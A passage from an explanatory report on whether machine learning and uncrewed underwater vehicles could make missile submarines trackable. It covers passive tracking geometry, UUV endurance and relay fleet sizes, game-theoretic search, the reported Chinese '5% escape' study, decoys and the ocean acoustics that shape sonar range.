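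After an hour, both submarines are to the north-east. If the listener now moves north at 5 kilometres per hour for another hour, A will still be to the north-east, 45 degrees from north, while B will be at 34 degrees. The manoeuvre reveals the distance because the listener knows how far it moved. If the listener had moved at a steady speed in a straight line throughout, it could not have worked out the distance, because some nearer, slower target and some farther, faster one would still have matched the bearings.

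A hunter trailing a submarine therefore has to keep changing course, so it must move faster than the submarine. If it zigzags 45 degrees either side of the submarine's course, it travels 41% farther and has to move at about 14 kilometres per hour to keep up with a submarine moving at 10. Turning by only 30 degrees reduces the extra distance to 15% but gives less information about range. Either way, the extra speed makes the hunter noisier and harms its sonar.

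American SSNs could trail Soviet submarines during the Cold War because they were quieter and could keep up without being heard. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Stefanick thinks it very unlikely that the United States will regain that acoustic advantage over Russia or China. He judges that trailing by bearings alone is unreliable over long periods without an advantage in both quietness and speed.

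Several listeners could cross their bearings instead, but the submarine might hear their messages.

### Following a target that gives its distance

The strongest experimental evidence for learned tracking comes from AIforUTracking, an EU-funded project to follow marine animals and underwater equipment. Its vehicles measure only their distance to the target, by exchanging acoustic signals with it. Masmitja, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *A reinforcement learning path planning approach for range-only underwater target localization* that the accuracy of this method depends heavily on the vehicle's path near the target.

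Vehicles that locate a target by measuring its distance do well to circle it. Each measurement places the target on a circle around the vehicle, and two circles cross at the possible positions. Suppose a vehicle measures a distance of 500 metres, moves 100 metres straight towards the target, and measures again. The correct distance is now 400 metres, and the circles just touch. If the vehicle measures 401 metres instead, the circles cross at two points, 63 metres to either side of the target. If it takes the second measurement from a quarter of the way round the target, a one-metre error shifts the estimate by only about a metre. A moving target makes the best path harder to calculate.

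The researchers trained policies in simulation and tested them at the port of Sant Feliu de Guíxols in Spain and in Monterey Bay in California. *Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Underwater Target Tracking*, the project's data page, reports more than 15 hours of experiments at sea. In Monterey Bay, a surface vehicle followed an underwater drone for several hours over more than 2.5 kilometres, according to *New algorithms enable the use of adaptive autonomous underwater vehicles*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Some vehicles' computers were too weak to run standard machine-learning software, so the team rewrote the network using basic mathematical operations.

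The learned policies matched analytical methods and beat them in some circumstances, according to *Reinforcement learning helps underwater robots to locate and track objects* (2023), an announcement by UPC, one of the universities involved. The trials are good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work in real water. They provide little evidence about following a submarine, because the acoustic signals removed the hardest parts of the problem. Each signal identified the target it came from and gave the vehicle a direct measure of the target's distance, and the vehicle did not have to stay hidden.

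Gallici and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, later tested faster targets and teams of vehicles in the study that introduced the fast simulator described in the previous section. In the more detailed simulator, one vehicle followed a target moving at 60% of the vehicle's speed for more than eight simulated hours. The average position error was 20 metres, but the vehicle lost the target in about 7% of runs. Three vehicles sharing their measurements followed a target moving at 80% of their speed with an average error of 3 metres and never lost it.

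The targets in these simulations also sent out signals and were always slower than their pursuers. The single vehicle stayed about 120 metres from its target on average, less than the length of an SSBN. At that distance a submarine would have a better chance of detecting its follower, and a sudden turn could cause a collision.

### Simulated teams and learned sensor choice

*Is FISHER All You Need in The Multi-AUV Underwater Target Tracking Task?* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes teams of underwater vehicles that track a target that does not send out a signal. A team has to stay close to the target, keep together and avoid obstacles all at once, and a badly balanced reward can teach it to do one of these at the expense of the others. To avoid designing a reward, the researchers use demonstrations that conventional controllers produce in a simpler simulation. A first stage trains the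 vehicles to imitate the demonstrations. A second stage trains a larger network on the resulting data to choose actions that lead to similar future positions.

Xie and colleagues report that the method outperforms other learning methods and copes well with dense obstacles. But the simulation gives each vehicle the target's relative position and velocity, which a tracker would have to estimate. The experiment therefore tests how well a team of vehicles can stay in formation around a target whose position it already knows.

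The study also assumes that the vehicles can always communicate. Xie and colleagues reason that messages should carry farther than the vehicles can detect a target, because a message travels only one way while a sonar pulse has to reach the target and come back. The same reasoning favours the submarine, which can probably hear any message that reaches a vehicle on its far side, as well as the sonar pulses.

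Tests on real robots have also used targets that are easy to detect. The policy in *AquaOrbit* (2026) ran entirely on board an underwater robot that used a camera to circle a target. The target carried an AprilTag, a printed square pattern that computers recognise easily. Researchers blocked the camera's view with a board and moved the tag with a long rod. The robot recovered after losing sight of the tag for about 2.5 seconds. This is evidence that the policy can recover from short interruptions, but a camera works only at close range in reasonably clear water, and a submarine carries no such tag.

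Starodubov and colleagues instead studied how to choose which sensor to use at each moment. They simulated a marina at Ayia Napa in Cyprus, with three cameras and two laser scanners. A small boat crosses the marina without sending out any signal. Once a second, a learned policy switches on one of the five sensors, and a particle filter updates the estimate of the boat's position. The team trained the policy by rewarding it for how much each reading actually reduced uncertainty. An earlier method by the same team calculates the expected reduction for every sensor before choosing one, which takes much more computing.

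Near the marina, the learned policy's average error was about 5 metres and it almost never lost the boat. Its error was within 2 metres of that from using all five sensors at once, which was usually slightly more accurate. In the farthest zone, the learned policy, the calculated method and the full set of sensors each lost the track about 45% of the time, while choosing sensors at random lost it more than 60% of the time. Starodubov and colleagues found that no sensor covered the boat's position during 17.9% of the time steps in that zone, and attribute the failures mainly to poor coverage.

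The result is encouraging for a navy that has many sensors but little power or bandwidth to run them, such as one monitoring a field of sonobuoys. But the simulation has only one boat and no sonar, and the program starts with three detections in a row, so the simulation does not test whether the program can pick out a submarine's weak signal among other contacts.

A hunter could try to recreate the easy conditions of the marine-animal experiments by attaching a beacon to an SSBN. Stefanick considers this very unlikely to work. Someone would have to reach a guarded submarine in or near port, and its owner could send underwater robots to inspect the hull. The owner could also detect any signal strong enough for the hunter to pick up.

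### Could UUVs trail missile submarines?

Some analysts nevertheless expect UUVs to become able to follow SSBNs without any such help. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, argues that the US military should assume that this will eventually happen. UUVs are cheaper than crewed submarines and put no crew at risk, so a navy could build many and replace its losses. AI could combine data from several types of sensor and coordinate large groups of UUVs. A slow, quiet UUV would be hard for an SSBN to hear, and the SSBN would give away its position if it used active sonar to look for one. Baker also expects designers to improve UUVs faster than navies can improve large crewed submarines.

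Baker acknowledges that UUVs still need better propulsion, energy storage and sonar, and that sending data in real time from deep water is still a long way off. Machine learning can help with coordination and with interpreting sonar data, but it does not increase battery capacity.

Stored energy severely limits how long an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) can trail a submarine. Stefanick describes a study by researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy, who calculated that a large American UUV with a proposed hydrogen and oxygen power source could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres per hour, which would take about 12 days. If the submarine sped up and the UUV had to follow at 19 kilometres per hour, it could travel only 560 kilometres, or about 29 hours. Even at the slower speed, trailing a submarine through a ten-week patrol would take six such vehicles in succession, not counting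 their journeys out and back. Diesel engines offer more range but are noisy. Small nuclear reactors would need so much quieting that, in Stefanick's view, the UUV would cost nearly as much as a nuclear-powered attack submarine without matching its abilities.

Trailing an SSBN for a whole patrol would therefore require a relay, in which a vehicle that is running low hands the submarine over to a fresh one. Nobody knows in advance where the handover will happen, so replacements have to be waiting throughout the patrol area. Stefanick assumes that a trailing vehicle can call for a replacement up to 10 kilometres away. On a grid with 10 kilometres between vehicles, each one covers 100 square kilometres, and 10 million square kilometres would take:

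10,000,000 ÷ (10 × 10) = 100,000 vehicles

More vehicles would be in transit or under repair. The figure for the patrol area is also low, since American SSBNs can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres. The number of vehicles depends on the square of the spacing between them, and communication range limits that spacing.

| Distance between vehicles | Vehicles for 10 million km² |
|---|---|
| 5 km | 400,000 |
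| 10 km | 100,000 |
| 20 km | 25,000 |
| 50 km | 4,000 |
| 200 km | 250 |

Stefanick considers 10 kilometres generous, because a signal would need a loud source to carry that far, and the SSBN could probably detect it. Spacing the vehicles about 14 kilometres apart in a grid would still leave every point within 10 kilometres of a vehicle and would halve the total to 50,000, which is hardly more practical.

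The estimate is much weaker if the vehicles do not have to communicate with one another through the water. Baker suggests that a UUV could surface to report. It could then summon a distant replacement by satellite, which would allow a smaller fleet, as the last row of the table shows. But on a 200-kilometre grid the nearest replacement might be 141 kilometres away, or 15 hours at 9.3 kilometres per hour. The trailing vehicle would have to keep reporting during that time, because the submarine could change course. If each report interrupted the trail for 20 minutes, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres per hour could travel 3.3 kilometres, which may be enough to escape a small vehicle's passive sonar. The vehicle could stay submerged by releasing small radio buoys, but it could carry only a limited number and the defender might notice them.

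A satellite relay would thus shrink the fleet to a size that a large navy could conceivably buy, but each vehicle would still have to follow a quiet submarine by passive sonar for days without being heard. Stefanick thinks UUVs are unlikely to manage this reliably in the next decade or two.

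## What happens when the submarine reacts?

A submarine that detects a hunter can slow down, turn away or release a decoy, so each side's best plan depends on what the other will do. Learned policies have followed evading targets well in simulation, but the evader in the most detailed published test follows rules that its designers wrote. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well these policies would follow an opponent that studies the hunter and changes its own behaviour.

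### Hiding as a game

Evasion lengthens a search. If half the submarines in a hunter's path hear it coming and move aside, the hunter's effective sweep width halves. In the earlier random-search example, this doubles the time needed for a 95% chance of detection from 150 hours to 300.

Reacting also has drawbacks for the submarine. Speeding up makes it louder. If it moves away at 3 kilometres per hour, it stays quiet, but after three hours it must still be within an area of about 250 square kilometres, compared with about 2,800 at 10 kilometres per hour.

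Planners can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to prepare for an opponent that reacts. Suppose a submarine can hide in a northern or a southern area, and the hunter has time to search only one. If the hunter searches the right area, its chance of finding the submarine is 60% in the north but only 30% in the south, where the water is noisier. The table gives the hunter's chance of success.

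| Hunter's plan | Submarine picks either area with equal chance | Submarine always hides north | Submarine always hides south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always search north | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| Always search south | 15% | 0% | 30% |
| Search north one time in three, at random | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The hunter does best by always searching north if the submarine is equally likely to hide in either area. But a submarine that notices this will hide in the south, and the hunter will never find it. The plan in the last row guarantees the hunter a 20% chance of finding the submarine wherever it hides. The submarine can keep that chance from going above 20%, whatever the hunter's plan, by hiding in the south two times in three.

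The hunter therefore spends most of its time where its sonar works worst, because a sensible submarine commander will usually hide there. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game with two directly opposed players and a finite number of options has a safe plan like this for each player. These plans often require random choices, because an opponent can exploit any predictable habit.

### Training against an opponent that changes

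Reinforcement learning finds the policy that earns the most reward against the simulated submarine. If that submarine is equally likely to choose either area, training will produce a policy that always searches north. The policy will score 30% when tested against the same simulated submarine, but the designers can't tell from that score that a submarine that always goes south could reduce it to zero.

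The same problem arises when one spacecraft chases another. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu et al., 2026) reviews learned policies for this task and concludes that claims about how well the policies transfer hold only for the opponent models, information assumptions and team sizes that researchers tested.

Self-play is meant to fix this by training both sides. The submarine learns to escape the current hunter, then the hunter learns to catch the improved submarine, and the process repeats. In the example, however, simple self-play gets stuck in a cycle. The hunter learns to search north, so the submarine moves south. The hunter follows it south, and the submarine moves back north. Each new version beats the opponent's last one, but neither side gets better overall.

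One remedy is to train each side against all the opponent's earlier versions. If half of the hunter's past versions searched north and half searched south, together they would find a submarine in the north 30% of the time and one in the south 15% of the time, so the submarine should go south. As the history grows, each side's average behaviour approaches its safe plan. The mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this works for games of this type. DeepMind used a related idea for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, by training a "league" of players with different strategies. Large games have far too many strategies for a league to cover, so training this way reduces the risk of losing to an unfamiliar strategy but does not eliminate it.

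In opponent modelling, the hunter instead uses past encounters to predict what this particular opponent will do and then exploits the prediction. In the example, a hunter that correctly predicts a submarine choosing either area with equal chance can raise its success rate from 20% to 30%. If the submarine has switched to the south, the rate falls to zero. Exploiting the prediction therefore improves the hunter's expected success rate only if it is more than two-thirds sure of its model.

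Competitions can test a policy against opponents that its designers did not write. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (2024) describes one such test bed, whose participants include the US Naval Research Laboratory and MIT. As in ASW, players see only part of what is happening and seldom earn a reward, but the game does not reproduce the difficulty of hearing a quiet submarine.

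### Learning from submarine captains

In 2019 Jules Jaffe, an oceanographer at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, proposed training a program on the decisions of submarine crews. Defense One's *How AI Will Transform Anti-Submarine Warfare* describes the plan, which had US Navy funding. A towed array may give a captain only a bearing to an adversary, so the captain has to decide where to go next to locate it. Jaffe pointed out that captains make such choices constantly while trying not to reveal that they have found the other submarine. He wanted to record the choices and their results, and eventually have the program outperform human crews at some of them.

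Jaffe called this reinforcement learning, and Defense One compared it with DeepMind's training of a program to play the board game Go. But this system learns from recorded expert choices, while Go programs became superhuman by playing against themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human games, then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played nearly five million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

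A program that only imitates captains has no direct way to become better than them, although it may be more consistent. It also tends to drift into unfamiliar situations. If it makes the right choice 99% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 decisions without a mistake. After a mistake, it may face a situation that good captains avoid, so the recordings it learned from contain few examples of how to recover.

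Offline reinforcement learning uses the recorded outcomes as well as the captains' choices. It can favour the decisions that worked best and combine good decisions from different captains. But the recordings contain no outcomes for tactics that no captain tried. In ASW, even the recorded outcomes are uncertain, because the recording of a captain who detects nothing looks the same whether he searched badly or searched empty water.

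Self-play avoids these limits because it can try anything, but it needs a simulator. Programmers can write down the rules of Go exactly, but for submarines they have to approximate how sound travels and guess how well the opponent can hear. A program could therefore become superhuman at the simulated game and still do badly at sea. It might work best to combine the two methods, so that the program first learns a sensible starting point from captains' decisions and then improves on it against simulated opponents. Summers and colleagues had proposed that order for active sonar a year before Jaffe's announcement.

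No results from Jaffe's project appear to have been published. The nearest later work is a master's thesis at the University of Maryland by Robertson (2024), in which a reinforcement learning program steers a simulated submarine past other vessels using hull-mounted passive sonar. The program learns from its own trials, without recordings of captains, and is meant to avoid collisions. The thesis addresses the same basic problem as Jaffe's project, which is choosing a course from passive sonar alone.

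### A simulated hunt for an evading fugitive

The clearest published experiment on searching for a target that reacts is set on land. *Adversarial Search and Tracking with Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sparsely Observable Environment* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) simulates a fugitive crossing a 51 by 51 kilometre area to reach a hideout. The searchers try to track the fugitive with fixed cameras, search parties on foot and helicopters, and they know only some of the hideouts. Forests reduce how far the searchers can see.

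The fugitive plans a short route that uses dense cover and takes evasive action when it detects a searcher. The searchers rarely see the fugitive, particularly early in training, when they search badly, so they get few rewards to learn from.

Wu and colleagues addressed this with a separate network that estimates where the fugitive is now. It has three parts:

- One part learns from past journeys where fugitives tend to be, given their starting point and the time since they set out.
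- Another assumes that the fugitive has kept the same course and speed since the last two sightings.
- A third decides how much to trust each of the others, in roughly the way a Kalman filter weighs a prediction against a new contact.

The result is eight possible locations, each with a probability and an area of uncertainty. The searchers receive these locations along with their own positions and learn where to move. During training, the program evaluates their actions using everything the team observes, but afterwards each searcher chooses its own moves.

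The researchers averaged the results over 50 simulated journeys.

| Search method | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules: intercept, or spiral around the last sighting | 52% |
| Hand-written rules that follow the location estimates | 38–47% |
| Learned policy without location estimates | 6–11% |
| Learned policy, estimates trained on journeys with almost no detections | 69% |
| Learned policy, estimates trained on journeys with active pursuit | 84% |

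Learning alone did much worse than ordinary rules, and adding the estimates to simple rules did not help. The gain came from learning how to use the estimates. The last two rows are particularly relevant to submarines. In the first set of past journeys, the searchers moved at random, so the fugitive seldom needed to escape. In the second, they pursued the fugitive, so the network could learn how it reacts. A navy may collect many tracks of submarines on routine patrols but very few of submarines trying to escape in a war, though the wartime tracks would be more useful.

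The fugitive reacts according to fixed, programmed rules and does not learn. The location network was trained on earlier journeys made under those same rules. The trained searchers also always make the same move given the same information, which a learning opponent could exploit. A stronger test would freeze the search policy, train a new fugitive against it and measure how far the 84% falls.

The conditions also favour the searchers. The helicopters are more than eight times as fast as the fugitive, and the whole area is about 2,600 square kilometres, roughly a thousandth of the area of the likely Russian bastions. Wu and colleagues also tried the method on small laboratory robots, with a projected circle representing the helicopter. The hand-written rules sent searchers to the wrong side of an obstacle, while the learned policy kept following the fugitive until it reached a hideout. The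 test shows that the policy can cope with real movement, but not whether it can cope with sonar.

Later research has extended pursuit games. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025) examines the trade-off between information and danger, which hunters also face when they decide whether to use active sonar or send a message. *AMBUSH* (2026) studies teams that cooperate to capture a target in complex surroundings. Neither paper includes a test against a real submarine.

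### The claim of a 5% chance of escape

In September 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported a study with a much more dramatic result. Chen wrote in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* that a team led by Meng Hao, a senior engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, had published it in August in the Chinese journal *Electronics Optics & Control*. None of the 18 abstracts on the web page for the August issue of Electronics Optics & Control (2025) mentions the system, although the journal may have released the study separately. Most public discussion relies on the newspaper's account.

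The system combines readings from sonobuoys dropped by helicopters with data from other underwater sensors, radar, and measurements of water temperature and salinity. It uses them to track the underwater situation, decide where to search next, and give the crew simple recommendations. According to heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape*, a voice assistant would deliver these in everyday language. The team hopes to add drones, surface ships and underwater vehicles later.

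Meng's team tested the system in computer simulations, where it succeeded about 95% of the time. The simulated submarine could zigzag, lie still or go quiet, and use decoys. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) also mentions drones as a countermeasure. These reports do not explain how the submarine chose among its options. If it followed a script, the system may have learned the script, as in the example with two areas. The result would be much more impressive if the submarine had trained against the finished system and still escaped only 5% of the time.

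The 5% is what remains after subtracting the 95%, which news outlets describe in different ways. DW refers to locating the target, heise online to locating and tracking it, and Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines* to identifying it. Chen writes that one submarine in 20 would escape both detection and attack. These are very different achievements, because a submarine that has been located can still escape tracking or attack. For example, if a hunter located 95% of submarines, kept track of 80% of those and hit 70% of the ones it tracked, about 47% of the submarines would survive.

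Even as a detection rate, 95% means little without the size of the search area and the time allowed. Under the random-search formula, any hunter reaches 95% after sweeping a total area three times the size of the search area. The table applies this to the hunter described earlier, which sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour.

| Search area | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 100 km², around a recent contact | 1.5 hours |
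| 10,000 km² | 150 hours |
| 3 million km², the likely Russian bastions | 45,000 hours, or about five years |

DW, heise online and VOI's *China's AI Technology Threatens To Dominate Submarines In Sea War* do not give the area, the time, the rate of false alarms or the loudness of the submarine. Helicopters usually search fairly small areas, often around a contact that another sensor has already made, so the simulation may well have resembled the first row. A 95% success rate in that case could be valuable for protecting warships, but it would pose little threat to an SSBN that nobody had found.

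Paul Schmitt, a specialist in naval warfare at the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful by evaluating data from many sensors and supporting human decisions. But he considered the fully integrated version optimistic for now, because the underwater environment is so complex and submarine designers keep responding to new methods of detection. Army Recognition notes that the system's performance outside controlled experiments is uncertain and that Chinese scientific publications can also serve to project technological strength. The result may still be correct, but that possible motive is a reason to want the details of the simulation before drawing conclusions about real submarines.

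### Learned evasion

The hunted submarine can use the same methods. Its crew also has to work out from faint sounds which vessels are nearby and where they are going, so better classification and tracking would give it more warning. Stefanick points out that an SSBN's ability to evade depends on its own arrays and signal processing as well as on its quietness. But software on an SSBN, like the hunter's software, cannot recover the other side's sound from overwhelming noise.

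Reinforcement learning could then help choose a response. The designers would reverse the hunter's reward, giving the submarine points for staying outside detection range and deducting them for noise or for leaving its patrol area. Published work on this is sparse. *Research on Stealth Assistant Decision System of Submarine Voyage Stage* (Sun, Jiao and colleagues, 2020) describes an early decision aid that uses neural networks to help a submarine stay hidden and avoid threats. The team tested it in simulation, which is a weakness for evaders as it is for hunters, because advice that works against a simulated hunter may fail against a real one with different sensors.

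An SSBN has an advantage over its hunter because its mission allows it to be cautious. It loses very little by moving away from a doubtful contact that turns out to be a fishing boat, whereas a hunter that reacts to every doubtful contact will run out of time or sonobuoys. Frequent manoeuvres could still make the submarine noisier or push it towards another sensor, so a submarine following a good evasion policy would often do nothing.

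### Decoys and synthetic signals

Deception adds false evidence to the hunter's picture rather than removing evidence, as evasion does. In RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal suggest that deception could be AI's strongest military use. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Geist's later view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine". He argues that AI could improve deception enough for nuclear deterrence to hold, whereas many people expect it to give commanders a clearer picture and make an attack on nuclear forces more likely to succeed.

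The arithmetic of false contacts supports part of this argument. In the earlier example, investigating one false contact every five hours lengthened a 150-hour search to 225 hours. If decoys raised the rate to one false contact an hour, the total would rise to 525 hours. To bring the total back to 225 hours, a classifier would have to dismiss four out of five false contacts immediately without dismissing the submarine.

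AI could make decoys more convincing. The generative networks that produced imitation signals for the Chinese torpedo study could also help design the sounds or echoes that a decoy emits. A planning program could choose where and when to use decoys, based on what the hunter probably already believes. A false contact where the hunter expects a submarine will attract more attention than one in an unlikely place.

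Classifiers are also vulnerable to small changes chosen to mislead them. Imagine a simple classifier that adds up 1,000 values from a spectrogram, counting half as evidence for a submarine and half as evidence against. Random changes of 0.01 in each value mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.3. An opponent who knows which values count in which direction can make changes of the same size that all push the same way, shifting the total by 10. Neural networks are more complicated but have a similar vulnerability. Exploiting it at sea would be difficult because the opponent seldom knows the network's details and the water alters the signal on its way to the sonar.

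*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese forces already practise changing how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an opponent's AI misidentifies them. The forces also train to feed false data to enemy systems and to notice when their own machines are wrong. These examples involve other kinds of sensors, so they show interest in deceiving AI but not success against sonar. Such deception is generally lawful. Opinio Juris (2026), discussing machines that deceive other machines, describes military deception as a well-established method of war, subject to narrow restrictions.

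The 92.2% recognition rate in the torpedo study does not support news claims such as the one in EurAsian Times that submarines could not evade a Chinese AI torpedo even with decoys. Decoy designers would also respond to a better classifier by building different decoys.

Stefanick claims less for deception than Geist and Blumenthal do. He treats decoys and jamming as two of several obstacles to strategic ASW, alongside natural noise and the difficulty of searching large areas. Algorithms can extract only limited information from noisy and deceptive data, and the defender can add uncertainty at every stage, from the first search to continuous tracking. His argument holds even if AI is not especially good at deception, as long as the hunter's errors accumulate over a long crisis or war.

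This seems the safer conclusion for SSBNs, because deception can also backfire. An undetected SSBN would gain little by releasing a decoy nearby, since the decoy might attract hunters to the area. A jammer hides a submarine's sound but can alert hunters that there may be something to hide. Both problems are smaller in a bastion, because the hunter already knows its general location and the defender can operate decoys well away from the real submarines.

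Decoys that imitate an SSBN for a whole patrol would face the same energy limits that make trailing difficult, and producing the false sound would use still more energy. But a defender near its own ports could replace decoys much more easily than a hunter far from home could replace its trailing vehicles.

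## What ocean data do these systems need, and who collects it?

To predict where sonar will work, navies need the temperature and salinity of the water from the surface to the deep ocean. They also need data on background noise and the seabed, and labelled recordings of vessels to train their classifiers. Civilian scientists collect much of the ocean data, which also serves climate research and weather forecasting. The United States and China have both funded large sensor networks, but China's plan to combine its sensors into a single real-time picture is still at the research stage.

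### How water bends sound

Sound travels faster in warmer, saltier or deeper water. A formula that Kenneth Mackenzie published in 1981 gives the speed c in metres per second. Without two small corrections, it is:

c = 1,449 + 4.59T − 0.053T² + 0.00024T³ + 1.34(S − 35) + 0.0163z + 0.00000017z²

T is the temperature in degrees Celsius, S is the salinity in grams of salt per kilogram of seawater, and z is the depth in metres. One extra degree adds about 4.6 metres per second to the speed of sound in near-freezing water and about 2.8 at 20°C. An extra gram of salt per kilogram adds about 1.3, and an extra 100 metres of depth adds about 1.6.

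The table applies the formula to a simple summer profile with a constant salinity of 35.

| Depth | Temperature | Speed of sound |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 20°C | 1,521 m/s |
| 200 m | 12°C | 1,500 m/s |
| 1,000 m | 5°C | 1,487 m/s |
| 3,000 m | 2°C | 1,508 m/s |
| 4,000 m | 2°C | 1,526 m/s |

Sound slows with depth at first because the water gets colder, then speeds up because the pressure keeps increasing while the temperature hardly changes. These speeds differ by less than 3%, but that is enough to bend sound, because the part of a wave that is travelling faster gets ahead and turns the wave towards the water where sound travels more slowly.

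Near the surface, sound therefore bends downwards. In the top 200 metres of this profile, the speed of sound falls by about 0.107 metres per second for every metre of depth, so sound follows an arc with a radius of 1,521 ÷ 0.107, or about 14 kilometres. If a ship's sonar is 5 metres below the surface, its farthest-reaching direct path grazes the surface, then curves down to a depth of 200 metres about 2.8 kilometres from the ship. A submarine at that depth but farther away is in a shadow zone, which direct sound from the sonar cannot reach. At a depth of 50 metres, the shadow zone starts 1.6 kilometres away. Sound from the submarine follows the same paths in reverse, so passive sonar has the same shadow zones.

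Sound travels slowest at a depth of around 1,000 metres and bends back towards that depth from above and below. In this profile, sound that starts there within about 12 degrees of horizontal never reaches the surface or a deep seabed. It loses little energy and can travel thousands of kilometres along this deep sound channel.

Sound from a shallow source can also curve down into the deep ocean and back up, returning to the surface tens of kilometres away in a ring called a convergence zone. In the example, the water must be deeper than about 3,800 metres, because the sound turns back up only after the sound speed has risen again to its surface value. A sonar may therefore detect a submarine in the ring but miss one much closer.

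Small temperature changes near the surface can greatly alter how far sonar can detect. If wind mixes the top 100 metres to an even temperature, pressure alone makes sound travel 1.6 metres per second faster at the bottom of the layer than at the top. Sound then bends upwards, reflects off the surface and stays in the layer, which is called a surface duct. At around 20°C, a temperature drop of 0.6 degrees across the layer would cancel this effect, and a larger drop would create a shadow zone, where sonar detects almost nothing. An ocean forecast that is wrong by one degree can therefore lead a sonar forecast to predict long-range detection in what is actually a shadow zone.

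### What a warmer ocean would change

In *Climate Change and Military Power* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2024), Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues estimated how global warming would affect detection ranges. They took temperatures and salinities from a climate model for 1970–1999 and 2070–2099, calculated average sound-speed profiles for each period, and used the BELLHOP acoustic model to estimate transmission loss. They studied three areas in the North Atlantic (the Greenland Sea, the waters beyond the Bay of Biscay, and the waters near Tenerife) and three in the western Pacific (the Sea of Japan, the Philippine Sea and the South China Sea).

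For passive sonar, they assumed that the sound could lose 80 decibels and remain detectable. The table gives some of the resulting maximum ranges.

| Area | Submarine depth | 1970–1999 | 2070–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the Bay of Biscay | 100 m | about 10 km | almost 100 km |
| Beyond the Bay of Biscay | 200 m | 60 km | under 20 km |
| Beyond the Bay of Biscay | 300 m | 35 km | under 20 km |
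| Greenland Sea | 300 m | 60 km | just over 20 km |
| Philippine Sea | example given for all depths | 10 km | 7 km |
| Sea of Japan | 100 m, sonar at a similar depth | 10 km | about 45 km |

Ranges shrank in most of the areas, mainly because a warmer surface bends sound more steeply downwards. They changed little near Tenerife and in the South China Sea. The two increases in the table are for submarines at 100 metres. A submarine that can dive deeper would avoid that depth, but it would be more exposed when it came up to communicate. North Korea's old submarines are noisy and cannot dive very deep, so they might become easier to find in the Sea of Japan.

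Active sonar also lost range in most cases. Beyond the Bay of Biscay, a larger shadow zone made it harder to detect submarines below 150–200 metres at distances of 10 to 40 kilometres. Hull-mounted sonars did worse against deeper submarines in every area examined.

The study assumed very high greenhouse gas emissions, the worst case climate scientists commonly model, and kept noise and submarine technology constant. It also used 30-year average profiles, which Gilli and colleagues argue makes their estimates conservative because averaging smooths out large short-term changes. But an average of days with a surface duct and days without one may not resemble any real day, so the results are better evidence of the direction of change than of the range on a given day.

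The ranges are also too long for the quietest submarines. Gilli and colleagues cite open sources that put American nuclear submarines at about 95 decibels. At that level, with the 62 decibels of noise from the first section's sonar example, an 80-decibel allowance would require an array gain of 47 decibels, compared with the example's 20.

### Four kinds of data

Different parts of a sonar system depend on different data, some of which go out of date much faster than others.

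| Data | Main use | Typical source | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, salinity and currents | Predicting how sound will travel | Floats, gliders, moorings, ships | Hours to weeks for a forecast |
| Background noise | Setting alarm thresholds, training classifiers | Hydrophones | Minutes to seasons |
| Seabed depth and composition | Predicting echoes and losses, navigation | Survey ships, sediment samples | Usually years |
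| Labelled recordings of vessels | Training and testing classifiers | Naval encounters, shipping recordings | Until the vessel or its condition changes |

Ocean data cannot replace recordings of target submarines, because even with a perfect temperature forecast, a navy could predict how a submarine's sound would travel but not what the submarine sounds like.

Satellites measure the temperature and height of the sea surface over huge areas, but they cannot directly measure the temperature 200 metres down. Forecasters rely heavily on Argo, an international programme with about 4,000 drifting floats, for data from below the surface. Each float typically measures temperature and salinity from a depth of 2,000 metres to the surface every ten days, and anyone can download the results. The floats are about 300 kilometres apart on average, which is adequate for tracking climate but coarse for sonar.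 Ocean Research Project, a group that has worked with US Navy scientists, explains that ocean features from metres thick to hundreds of kilometres across affect sound.

The seabed matters most in shallow water, where sound reflects off it repeatedly. Mud, sand and rock absorb different amounts of sound, and a depth map doesn't show which is present. In 2022 researchers set off small explosive charges over the New England Mud Patch, an area of fine sediment 95 kilometres south of Martha's Vineyard, and recorded the sound with five moored instruments. *Blinded Evaluation of Oceanic Sound Source Locations via Sequential Bound Estimation* (2026) uses those recordings to test methods of locating a source. Few parts of the ocean have been studied as closely as this area. Other teams had already surveyed it with seismic equipment and sediment cores, so researchers could check their acoustic estimates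 against direct measurements.

### Where machine learning helps

Machine learning can speed up ocean forecasting. A conventional model divides the ocean into cells and calculates how water, heat and salt move between them, which usually takes a supercomputer. A learned model trains on decades of reconstructed ocean conditions to predict tomorrow's conditions from today's. It can produce a forecast in minutes or less, so forecasters can run many versions with slightly different starting conditions and see how much the results vary.

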